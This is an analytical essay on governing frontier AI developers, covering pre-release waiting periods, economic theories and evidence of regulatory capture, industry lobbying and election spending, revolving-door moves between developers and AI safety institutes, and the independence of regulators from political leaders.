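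Rules written too early can also lock in mistakes. Dean Ball made this case in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He proposed that developers disclose how they test their models and reduce risks, while states hold off on several kinds of AI law for a three-year learning period, so that lawmakers would know more when they wrote permanent rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, share the worry about hasty fixes, which they compare to the shortcuts that programmers take on a deadline and have to fix later. But the fixes they object to are old laws, such as export controls, stretched to cover AI, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency.

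Three years is a long time to wait when developers release several generations of models a year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The Institute for Progress takes a middle position that better suits this pace. It calls slowing AI down a drastic step and wants the government to prepare now with measures that do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated. These include finding out how far companies have automated their research and deciding in advance which activities would justify a limit. The institute also argues that limiting automated AI research wouldn't have to slow innovation overall, because companies could move people and computers to applying AI in other fields.

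To enforce even a well-timed rule, officials would need to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and know whether a company's researchers were quietly using one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that written risk reports would stop a company determined to game them. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law but works by a separate one. A waiting period therefore depends on the embedded evaluators, who could see what the new model is doing each day.

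The right length for the wait depends on how much testing the agency can do in that time. Stein and colleagues estimated that testing one model would take 25 to 225 person-months. A unit of 38 people working on nothing else could put in 76 person-months in 60 days and about 114 in 90. That would be enough for a model at the lower end of the range, but only a third to a half of the work for one at the upper end. The passage that Häggström quotes lets the agency lengthen the wait. A power to shorten it would be just as useful, because it would give developers a reason to provide everything the testers need on the first day.

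## How industry influences its regulators

The length of a waiting period, and who has to wait, could be worth billions of dollars to a frontier developer. Developers therefore work hard to influence the people who write and enforce such rules. Much of this influence is useful, because officials can't write workable rules for a technology they don't understand. It becomes regulatory capture only when it consistently turns regulation away from the public interest.

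### Why small groups beat large ones

Much of the modern debate starts from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. In return, companies offer votes, campaign money and jobs for former officials.

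Suppose a rule would give five companies $100 million each and cost 100 million households $7 each, for a net loss of $200 million. No household will bother to fight over $7, but each company would willingly spend $10 million on lobbying. ProMarket (2021), the University of Chicago's economics site, traces this reasoning to Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups find it easier to act together.

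Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A critical essay in ProMarket calls his evidence crude because it rested mainly on two short case studies, one of trucking rules and one of occupational licences. In the trucking case, railways wanted American states to set low weight limits for lorries, and farmers wanted high ones. Limits were higher where more farmers owned lorries, so the outcome depended on which other groups had organised.

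### Paying an agency to report what it finds

Stigler treated government as a single seller of favours. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in a 1991 paper on the politics of government decision-making, separated the legislature from the agency that works for it. In their model, the agency sometimes finds evidence that would hurt the company. It can hide this evidence without the legislature knowing, but it can't invent any. The company will pay the agency to stay silent, up to the amount it would lose if the agency reported the evidence.

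Say that an agency finds a flaw in a model, and that reporting it would force a delay costing the developer $100 million. The developer can't hand over cash, so it has to use clumsier favours, such as political support or the prospect of a job. If it has to spend $5 to give officials something they value at $1, its best offer is worth $20 million to them. The agency reports the flaw only if

s ≥ R / (1 + λ)

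Here s is the agency's reward for reporting, R is what the developer would lose, and λ is the waste in paying by indirect means (4 in this example, because $4 of every $5 is lost). A legislature that wants honest reports must therefore make them worth at least $20 million to the agency.

The legislature can also reduce what the agency's silence is worth. If strict rules on gifts and jobs raised the developer's cost to $10 per $1 of benefit, the necessary reward would fall to $10 million. Laffont and Tirole's main conclusion was that governments should reduce how much the company stands to gain or lose from the agency's report. For AI, this favours measures in the middle of the enforcement pyramid. An order to disable one risky feature might cost the developer $25 million instead of $100 million, so a reward of $5 million would be enough. However, milder orders also give developers less reason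 to prevent flaws.

A second source of information has a similar effect. If a whistleblower or an outside tester has a 75% chance of exposing the flaw anyway, the agency's silence is worth only $25 million to the developer. Biber's work on Congress suggests that few real agencies get any reward for an unwelcome finding, so these cheaper protections probably matter more than the reward.

### Shared outlook and too much information

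Officials in Laffont and Tirole's model know that they are hiding something. By contrast, the legal scholar James Kwak, writing in 2013 about financial regulators before the 2008 crisis, described "cultural capture", in which officials sincerely come to share the industry's beliefs. He thought they were more likely to adopt a view if it came from people they identified with, saw as higher in status or knew socially. A ban on gifts does not prevent this kind of influence, because it doesn't depend on gifts.

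AI evaluation institutes are especially exposed to industry influence because they depend on developers for access and recruit from the same small profession as developers do. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the institutes' relationship with industry as productively close but notes critics' concern that it might affect the institutes' impartiality. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a tester accepted a developer's explanation because it was right or out of deference to a former colleague.

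Companies can also give an agency more information than it can handle. Another legal scholar, Wendy Wagner, called this "information capture" in 2010. American agencies must consider comments on a proposed rule, and a court may overturn the rule if they ignore an important one. Companies face no penalty for sending too much. As the file grows, groups with little money drop out of the discussion, and officials end up debating technical details with only the people who can still follow them.

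If a developer answered a request with 50,000 pages of agents' logs, an official reading 20 pages an hour would need 2,500 hours, well over a year of work. AI tools for reading documents should make it harder to overwhelm regulators this way, although companies can also use AI to write more.

### Telling capture from ordinary influence

An agency that agrees with a company may simply have been persuaded by a good argument. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss called for a higher standard of proof for claims of regulatory capture. Under Carpenter's three-part test, anyone making such a claim must state what the public interest requires, in terms that someone could dispute; show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted; and show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

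The book also distinguishes strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation but not eliminated them, so the remedy is to repair the agency instead of abolishing it.

The best evidence on lenient regulators shows why the third part of the test matters. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed, so federal examiners inspect a bank whether or not it is in trouble. Federal and state examiners apply the same rules and give the same type of rating. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the data covered state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

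Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners, who partly undid this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in ratings of bank management, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. States that were more lenient than the federal examiners had more bank failures, which suggests their leniency delayed fixing the banks' problems.

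State bank examiners' leniency looks like capture, and Agarwal and colleagues named capture by local industry as part of the explanation in an earlier version of their paper. In the 2013 version, they attributed the leniency mainly to concern for the local economy, with local unemployment having the largest effect. State agencies also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The data did not support corruption or the hope of jobs in banking as explanations. At least part of the excessive leniency therefore came from examiners' wish to keep a weak local economy from getting worse, which did not depend on lobbying by banks.

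California is in a similar position, because much of the AI industry is there and the state would lose jobs and tax revenue if developers shrank. The study suggests that California's officials will be gentler than New York's or Brussels's even if no company asks them to be. AI oversight has one advantage over bank oversight, which is that New York can investigate a developer without waiting for California to finish. Bank examiners take turns, and Agarwal and colleagues found that this was more lenient than having federal examiners at every examination.

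### How companies influence AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews about industry influence on American AI policy, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people or groups from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four from European and British organisations. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewers showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

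| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and events for officials |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding laboratories and professorships |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data while publicising good uses |
| Status | 7 | Presenting people who build AI as the only ones who understand it |
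| Influence through the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Only one interviewee mentioned Wagner's concern about overloading officials with information. Kwak thought that financial regulators had identified with banks. No interviewee said the same of regulators and the AI industry, but there were hardly any AI regulators yet. One former congressional staffer said that companies preferred to argue about technical details because they have most of the data and officials lose those arguments.

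Most interviewees did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy. They mainly worried that the rules would end up weak or nonexistent. The counts measure how many interviews raised a channel of influence, not how much that channel changed policy, and the sample wasn't random. Several interviewees worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The count is less informative than it looks because it depends on the readers' judgment and the choice of articles. Two people read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they then settled their differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles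 from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 sampled from Reuters.

Many of the 249 instances also fail Carpenter's test. The list includes violations of existing law, such as copyright or privacy law, which may be serious but don't require any influence over a regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their list is more useful for showing investigators where to look.

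### What companies put in writing

If Wagner's theory applied to AI, we might expect companies to fill public consultations with technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), using public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten US federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and removed short ones and near-copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

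A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how many times as many sources other groups cited in comments of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | No clear difference |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | No clear difference |
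| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while their trade associations cited much more law. Companies may be leaving the legal arguments to their associations. Businesses did not cite themselves unusually often. In that part of the analysis, 38 of the 779 organisations made 55% of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and nine universities. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. The share was 64% when businesses cited their own research.

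Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone provide little support for the theory of information capture. That is fair, but their study is a weak test of the theory. They removed appended reports and other supplementary files, where a company would put large amounts of technical material. "Business" covers every company that commented, so the results may not apply well to the few frontier developers. The study also can't show whether any citation changed a rule. Earlier research they summarise found that agencies respond to comments, and to businesses more than to others. But a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

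Public comments are also the part of a company's lobbying that it expects its critics to read. Wei and colleagues, citing press reports, note that companies that publicly support AI regulation are often much less supportive in private.

### Drafting the European code of practice

The EU's code of practice is a better case for studying influence because its successive drafts are public. The AI Office invited nearly 1,000 participants in September 2024, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Independent experts chaired the working groups and published three drafts before the final version of July 2025. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that this gave the largest companies privileged access while civil society groups had little chance to speak.

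The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The final code requires developers to assess the first four every time. Developers still have to consider the other two, but they have more freedom to decide how much those subjects matter. Birhane and colleagues describe the change as a dilution that made protections for human rights optional.

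The code therefore moved in the direction companies had lobbied for, which meets much of Carpenter's test. The remaining dispute is whether the change served the public interest. A defender could argue that the AI Act's strictest rules cover risks specific to the most capable models, and that discrimination is not one of them because small models can discriminate too. This argument is reasonable for discrimination but much weaker for automated AI research, which depends on highly capable models and is now central to the debate about pacing. The companies also did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

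### Lobbying and election money

The advocacy group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, reported that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels that year, 77% of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

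Election spending has grown much faster. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't co-ordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes what its backers see as excessive AI regulation. It raised about $125 million in 2025, more than 12 times what Congress gives CAISI in a year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

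Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, so developers are funding both sides of the argument, though not equally. None of this money goes to a regulator, but it can still affect one because legislators decide the regulator's powers and budget, and they may remember what happened to a colleague who wrote a strict law.

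### Three accusations of capture

The most common accusation is that companies weaken oversight. To support it, a critic must show that a rule became weaker after companies objected and that nothing else explains the change better. The RAISE Act comes close to meeting this standard. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After heavy lobbying, Governor Hochul negotiated changes that cut the fines by 90% and removed the ban.

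The governor also had a public reason for the changes, which was to bring the law closer to California's so that developers would not face conflicting duties. That could explain the missing ban, but it explains the smaller fines less well, since a company can follow the same rules in two states with different penalties. The changes also created DIGIT, which may strengthen enforcement. If this was capture, it was weak capture, because New York still has more oversight than it had before.

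David Sacks makes the opposite accusation. He called the plan Dario Amodei published in November 2026 "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The idea is that a company that can afford to follow strict rules uses them to shut out rivals that can't. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more generally that laws written for one technology tend to entrench the companies that already dominate it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that sincere campaigners can help such companies without meaning to. Economists call this "bootleggers and Baptists", after the bans on Sunday alcohol sales that Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers profited from.

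Fixed compliance costs do take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A cost of $20 million a year is 4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but only 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, whose heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If Anthropic wanted to exploit its cost advantage, it would presumably want the rules to cover small rivals. The federal FRONTIER Act reserves its licensed verifiers for companies ten times the size of SB 53's threshold.

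In Wei and colleagues' interviews, only three experts discussed using AI rules to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had little to protect because they had yet to turn their models into successful products, but that reason no longer holds. The other said that regulation adds little to the barrier to entry that billion-dollar training runs already create, which is still a good point.

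How Amodei's waiting period would affect competition depends on its wording. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If a 90-day wait applies only to models more capable than any before them, the leader has to stop while its rival catches up, so the leader gains nothing from the rule. If each company has to wait whenever its new model is much better than its own previous one, both slow down and the leader stays ahead. Sacks's accusation would be much stronger against a bill with the second wording.

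A duty to be able to switch a model off could also shut out rivals, because companies that publish their models' weights would be unable to meet it. The tighter chip export controls that Amodei wants would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, whether or not the controls improved safety. Neither proposal proves bad faith, because both also have a plausible safety purpose. Anthropic's self-imposed delays are some evidence that its concern is sincere, since they slow it down relative to competitors that haven't made the same promise.

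People who allege regulatory capture also have interests. Sacks is a technology investor. Wei and colleagues warn that some companies complain about capture when it suits them, and cite research on Boston, where critics' claims that the taxi industry had captured its regulator helped to justify deregulating rides for hire.

Ball raises a third possibility, that other interest groups capture the regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, all of whom have strong lobbies. A central AI regulator would give them one place to ask for protection, such as a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Stigler had described licensed occupations seeking similar protection. Richard Epstein likewise argues in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) that interest-group politics still thrives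 but that industry often loses to other groups.

A rule that protects a group's income without reducing any risk in the regulator's mandate is a sign of capture. DIGIT has little scope to make such a rule because its law is about catastrophic harm, but the AI Office has more. In its first formal requests, the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, which matters greatly to publishers and musicians, and only some developers about safety. This isn't capture, because Parliament and the member states gave the office the copyright task. However, organised rights holders will want it to spend its time on their concerns, and people who might one day be harmed by a rogue model have no comparable lobby.

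### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent research funding, stricter ethics rules and better access for civil society. They drew these suggestions from interviews and earlier literature, and nobody has tested them on AI regulators. Most of the experts they interviewed doubted that disclosing lobbying would be enough to limit it. But disclosure does make influence easier to study, since nobody could have calculated the 77% figure for Brussels without registered meetings.

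The banking study gives indirect support for spending more on regulators, because poorly resourced state agencies were more lenient. It also supports giving the final decision to an authority that doesn't depend on the developer's local economy. The strongest evidence for any safeguard is still the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors became far more honest once the companies they checked no longer chose and paid them. The experiment studied private auditors, but their incentives also affect any regulator that relies on their work.

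Some evidence also supports the use of official public advocates. Many American states pay an office to argue for consumers when a regulator sets electricity prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators in states with such an office allowed power companies lower returns. States that create one may differ in other ways, so the office may not account for the whole difference in returns.

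An advocate for stricter measures would suit the AI Office's compliance dialogues, where officials now meet privately with the developer and hear from nobody with the opposite interest. Two or three specialists with security clearance could read the same documents and argue for those measures. They would need a budget that neither the developers nor the AI Office's managers could cut, and a right to a written answer when the office rejected their advice.

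## Moving between companies and government

An independent advocate would have to recruit from the same small profession as regulators and developers. Most people who can judge a frontier model learned how at a company that builds them, and many who enter government will later return to industry. A regulator would understand the models less well without these people, but hiring them makes it depend on staff who used to work for the companies it oversees, or who may want to work for them later.

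These moves, which critics call the revolving door, can affect an official's work in three ways. An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. The same hope can also make an official tougher, because finding difficult problems is a good way to impress an employer. And an official who came from a company may keep its outlook, regardless of where they work next. A waiting period before officials can take a company job might reduce leniency motivated by the hope of being hired, but it would not change an outlook they brought from a previous employer.

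### Lenient patent examiners and tough lawyers

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office, where many examiners leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) covers more than a million applications. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical specialty, so examiners can't pick the easy ones, and the study could compare how the same examiner treated different firms.

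Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who normally grants 60 of every 100 applications would grant about 8 to 11 more to such a firm. Examiners also granted 6.2–11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, perhaps to keep other job options open. The patents they granted to future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

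Two further results make it less likely that the examiners just liked certain firms, or that firms hired whoever had been lenient with them. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to find work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. These results don't require an explicit deal, since an unspoken understanding would produce them too.

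Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seem to behave differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tracked 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. In cases with damages, these lawyers had won more money before leaving than their colleagues had.

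The toughest SEC staff were those who later joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the agency. When staff went on to a firm at the 75th percentile for the number of such cases, rather than the median, their SEC cases had 28% higher damages, were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and were 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. But on some measures, future recruits of these specialist firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. This may be because contacts are worth more than skill in court in those jobs.

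The study covers only cases that the SEC brought. An SEC lawyer who wanted to please a defence firm could do more for it by dropping an investigation, and the SEC doesn't publish those decisions. The study also leaves out the agency's leaders. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC staff inconclusive and think the neglected risk lies with the leaders.

deHaan and colleagues also tested whether an earlier job matters. In a smaller set of 195 observations, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms got much the same results as everyone else. That is some evidence against an inherited outlook, though a sample this small could miss a modest effect. Officials can also pick up an outlook on the job. An essay in ProMarket notes that SEC lawyers constantly deal with defence lawyers and hardly ever meet the lawyers who sue companies for investors.

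### Evidence from banks, and why the studies disagree

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of current and former American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when their agency was being strict, although the number joining the agencies rose by much more. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left at those times. The most likely reason more left is that strict enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable to banks. Lucca and colleagues admit that the test is crude and can't show whether any official did a favour for a particular bank.

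*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), by Shive and Forster, found that when American financial firms announced they were hiring a former regulator as an executive, their shares gained 0.6% relative to their industry. Over the next quarter, the volatility specific to each firm's shares was about 7.5% lower than average, and the firms reduced their debt relative to their assets. Investors might still have been expecting favours, but the study found little sign of lighter public enforcement in the two years before or after the hire. Its data didn't cover confidential supervision, so it can rule out only flagrant favours.

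I would expect part of the disagreement to disappear if all four studies measured the same thing.

The patent study compared how an individual examiner treated different firms. The other studies compared groups of people or totals for whole agencies, and those methods can hide a favour to a single firm.

The jobs also differ. A patent examiner pleases a law firm by approving its applications, and busy supervisors sign off on most decisions without checking them closely. An SEC lawyer shows skill to potential employers by fighting hard in court, and the company on trial is usually not one of them.

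Government testers of AI models try to break a model's safeguards, and they also judge whether the flaws they find are serious enough to delay a release. They will probably test hard, because breaking the safeguards shows their skill to a company that might hire them. They may be more lenient in judging severity, because avoiding a delay saves that company money and few outsiders see the reasoning. A regulator could therefore let people who may return to industry run the tests, but give the decision on severity to someone who isn't looking for a job there.

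### Who has moved in AI

All three of the main Western bodies have senior specialists from developers. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before becoming UK AISI's chief technology officer in 2023 and its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the institute, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, but the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page now lists him as a former chief scientist. Transformer reported that the head of AI safety at CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, in mid-2026 was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. The White House had removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, after four days. In Brussels, the AI Office's lead on AI safety came from Google.

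Other specialists moved from one public body to another. The AI Office recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI, and its first safety hire, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, according to Transformer. Adam Beaumont left the British intelligence agency GCHQ to run UK AISI for about a year, then returned. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology founder and government adviser who helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

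Many officials have also moved from government to companies. Britain's science department, DSIT, housed UK AISI until the government abolished the department in 2026. DSIT published the terms on which its senior staff left, and these show that its head of AI engineering finished work on 1 December 2025 and started at Anthropic the next day. In the United States, Dean Ball, who proposed private certifiers for AI and helped draft the White House's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026, according to Financial News (2026).

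Developers will probably hire more officials as governments pass more AI laws. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that American companies appointed 10.3–28.9% more former regulators after the rules governing them became substantially stricter. Outsiders cannot count departures among AISI's technical staff, because DSIT published its advice only for the senior grades.

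### Rules on shares and new jobs

The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* and Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* describe the American federal rules, which cover staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre. The EU's Staff Regulations cover the AI Office's staff, and New York's Public Officers Law covers DIGIT's staff.

| Body | While in office | After leaving |
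|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The chair sold stakes in companies within the institute's remit; the careers page gives no rule on staff shareholdings | Conditions vary by person and can include a ban on lobbying for up to two years |
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | Staff stay out of matters that affect their own finances, or a company with which they are negotiating a job | Permanent ban on representing anyone in a specific case they worked on; two years for a wider range of cases; one or two years without lobbying for senior officials |
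| AI Office | Staff may not keep interests in companies under the Commission's authority that could impair their independence | Staff report new jobs for two years, and the Commission can forbid one that conflicts with its interests; senior officials may not lobby it for a year |
| DIGIT | Staff may not have interests in substantial conflict with their duties | Two years without appearing before their old agency; permanent ban on cases they worked on |

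Most of these rules let former officials take a job with a new employer but restrict what they can do for that employer. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, couldn't appear before the agency for a year after he joined a law firm. He could still advise the firm's clients behind the scenes, as the watchdog group POGO points out in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*.

Exceptions can loosen the British conditions. When a deputy director for international AI policy joined Anthropic in March 2025, DSIT barred her from engaging with the government for three months and from lobbying for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year. But the same terms let her share the company's research with the government and work on its agreement with Anthropic.

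Developers give employees much of their pay in shares, which usually "vest", or become the employee's own, in stages over several years. An official whose shares were still vesting would have a direct interest in the company's success. American conflict-of-interest law covers any financial interest, including unvested shares. A separate law bars private top-ups of federal pay, so a developer can't let shares keep vesting as a reward for government service. The EU's rules refer only to interests in general, and the published British terms for UK AISI's chair address stakes he already held.

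People who resign normally lose any equity that hasn't vested. If a researcher has $4 million in shares vesting evenly over four years and leaves after one, she gives up $3 million. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to about $195,000 a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so the lost shares are worth about 15 years' salary at that maximum. She would take this loss before any conflict-of-interest rule applied.

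### What the remedies cost in recruits

Waiting periods appear to deter few people from working in government, according to the best available data. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used payroll records for 22 million US federal employees. Some limits on later jobs apply only above a certain salary, and they found salaries bunched just below that threshold, especially at agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some officials apparently accepted lower pay to avoid the limits. Removing the limits would make regulators almost 3% more lenient, while tightening them would reduce the supply of federal workers by only 0.14%, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*.

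Those estimates are averages across the whole government, and AI specialists have much better outside offers than most federal employees. Their skills would also go out of date during a year away from the field. Tabakovic and Wollmann, despite finding so much leniency, warn that waiting periods could deter talented people and weaken an incentive to work hard. A short, paid wait would have smaller drawbacks. If ten people a year left UK AISI on its top ordinary salary of £145,000, paying each for six months would cost £725,000, or about 1% of the institute's budget.

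A short wait can also protect confidential information, because facts about models become outdated quickly. Rishi Sunak, who created UK AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic 14 months after leaving office. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments thought the gap had made his inside knowledge less current, though it couldn't show that all of it was obsolete (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*). Contacts stay useful for much longer, so a ban on lobbying should last longer than the wait.

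Recusal, where an official stays out of decisions about a particular company, barely affects recruitment but can greatly reduce capacity. If three of a unit's four biology testers came from the same developer, only one could test that developer's models. Recusal also works badly for the most senior officials, whose decisions affect the whole industry. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior job at Anthropic in 2026 while still chairing ARIA, a British agency that funds research. Anthropic said he would recuse himself from matters involving the company (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, saw a clear conflict of interest and asked ministers whether any conflict would ever be too serious for recusal (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA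 governance*).

Selling shares removes the conflict more completely, but it can be very expensive for the official. UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, had invested early in Anthropic. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* shows that he sold that stake and others at their June 2023 prices, so that he couldn't profit from events after his appointment. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At those values, a $100,000 stake would have grown to $22.5 million, ignoring dilution from new shares. The US government reduces the cost of selling slightly by letting officials who have to sell postpone the capital gains tax if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds.

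In a secondment, a company or institute lends an employee to the government. The specialist keeps their job and shares, which makes secondments the easiest way to recruit but the worst for independence. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* describes how the Tony Blair Institute hired the official leading the government's AI programme and then lent them straight back to their old job. Secondments from universities or other public bodies avoid most of this problem, as long as those employers don't depend on developers for money.

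Higher public pay is the only one of these remedies that directly helps recruitment, and it would also help retention. Lucca and colleagues found that bank regulators with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others, when the median stay was six years. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Matching developers' pay is unrealistic, because paying each of the 38 people in the AI Office's safety unit $1 million a year would use up most of the whole office's budget. A smaller raise could still persuade some people to stay another year or two.

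Governments can also train specialists who have never worked for a developer. Xander Davies joined UK AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and leads a team there that attacks models' safeguards. But training takes years, and developers recruit from the same programmes. In 2025, alumni of the research organisation GovAI went to UK AISI, the US Senate and Google DeepMind.

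Officials who have never worked in industry may still lack independence. The patent office hires most of its examiners straight from university, yet they favoured their future employers, while the SEC lawyers who came from private firms were no more lenient than their colleagues. On this evidence, governments should worry more about where officials go next than about where they came from. Specialists would have less reason to please developers if they could build a career in public bodies, moving between UK AISI, the AI Office and agencies such as GCHQ. However, the AI Office can hire only EU citizens.

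## Independence from political leaders

Officials who are independent of AI companies can still lose their jobs for displeasing a minister. Governments make some agencies partly independent of ministers to reduce this risk. The usual argument for this independence is that politicians face an election within a few years, while the accident that a safety rule prevents may be decades away, so they have more to gain from relaxing the rule than from keeping it.

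### The parts of independence

The most visible part of an agency's independence is who appoints its head, for how long, and on what grounds the head can be dismissed. A minister who can dismiss the head at will rarely has to, because the head knows the risk and acts accordingly. Whoever sets the budget can punish an agency by cutting its funding, without changing its legal powers. Some governments let a minister overrule an agency's decision, while others leave that to the courts. Control over publication matters most for evaluation institutes, which get much of their influence from what they publish.

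| | CAISSI | AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Commerce Department appoints; the White House has removed one | Commission appoints one of its own officials | Government appoints; no law protects the post |
| Budget | Congress, every year | Commission proposes; Parliament and member states decide | Treasury and parent department |
| Power to overrule | Findings bind nobody | Commission takes the formal decisions | Findings bind nobody |
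| Publication | Officials halted most reports in June 2026 | Commission | The institute, though ministers could stop it |

Political scientists use such arrangements to score an agency's independence. An index that Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2002 covers an agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and its powers. Each item scores between 0 (dependent) and 1 (independent), and the index is the average of these scores.

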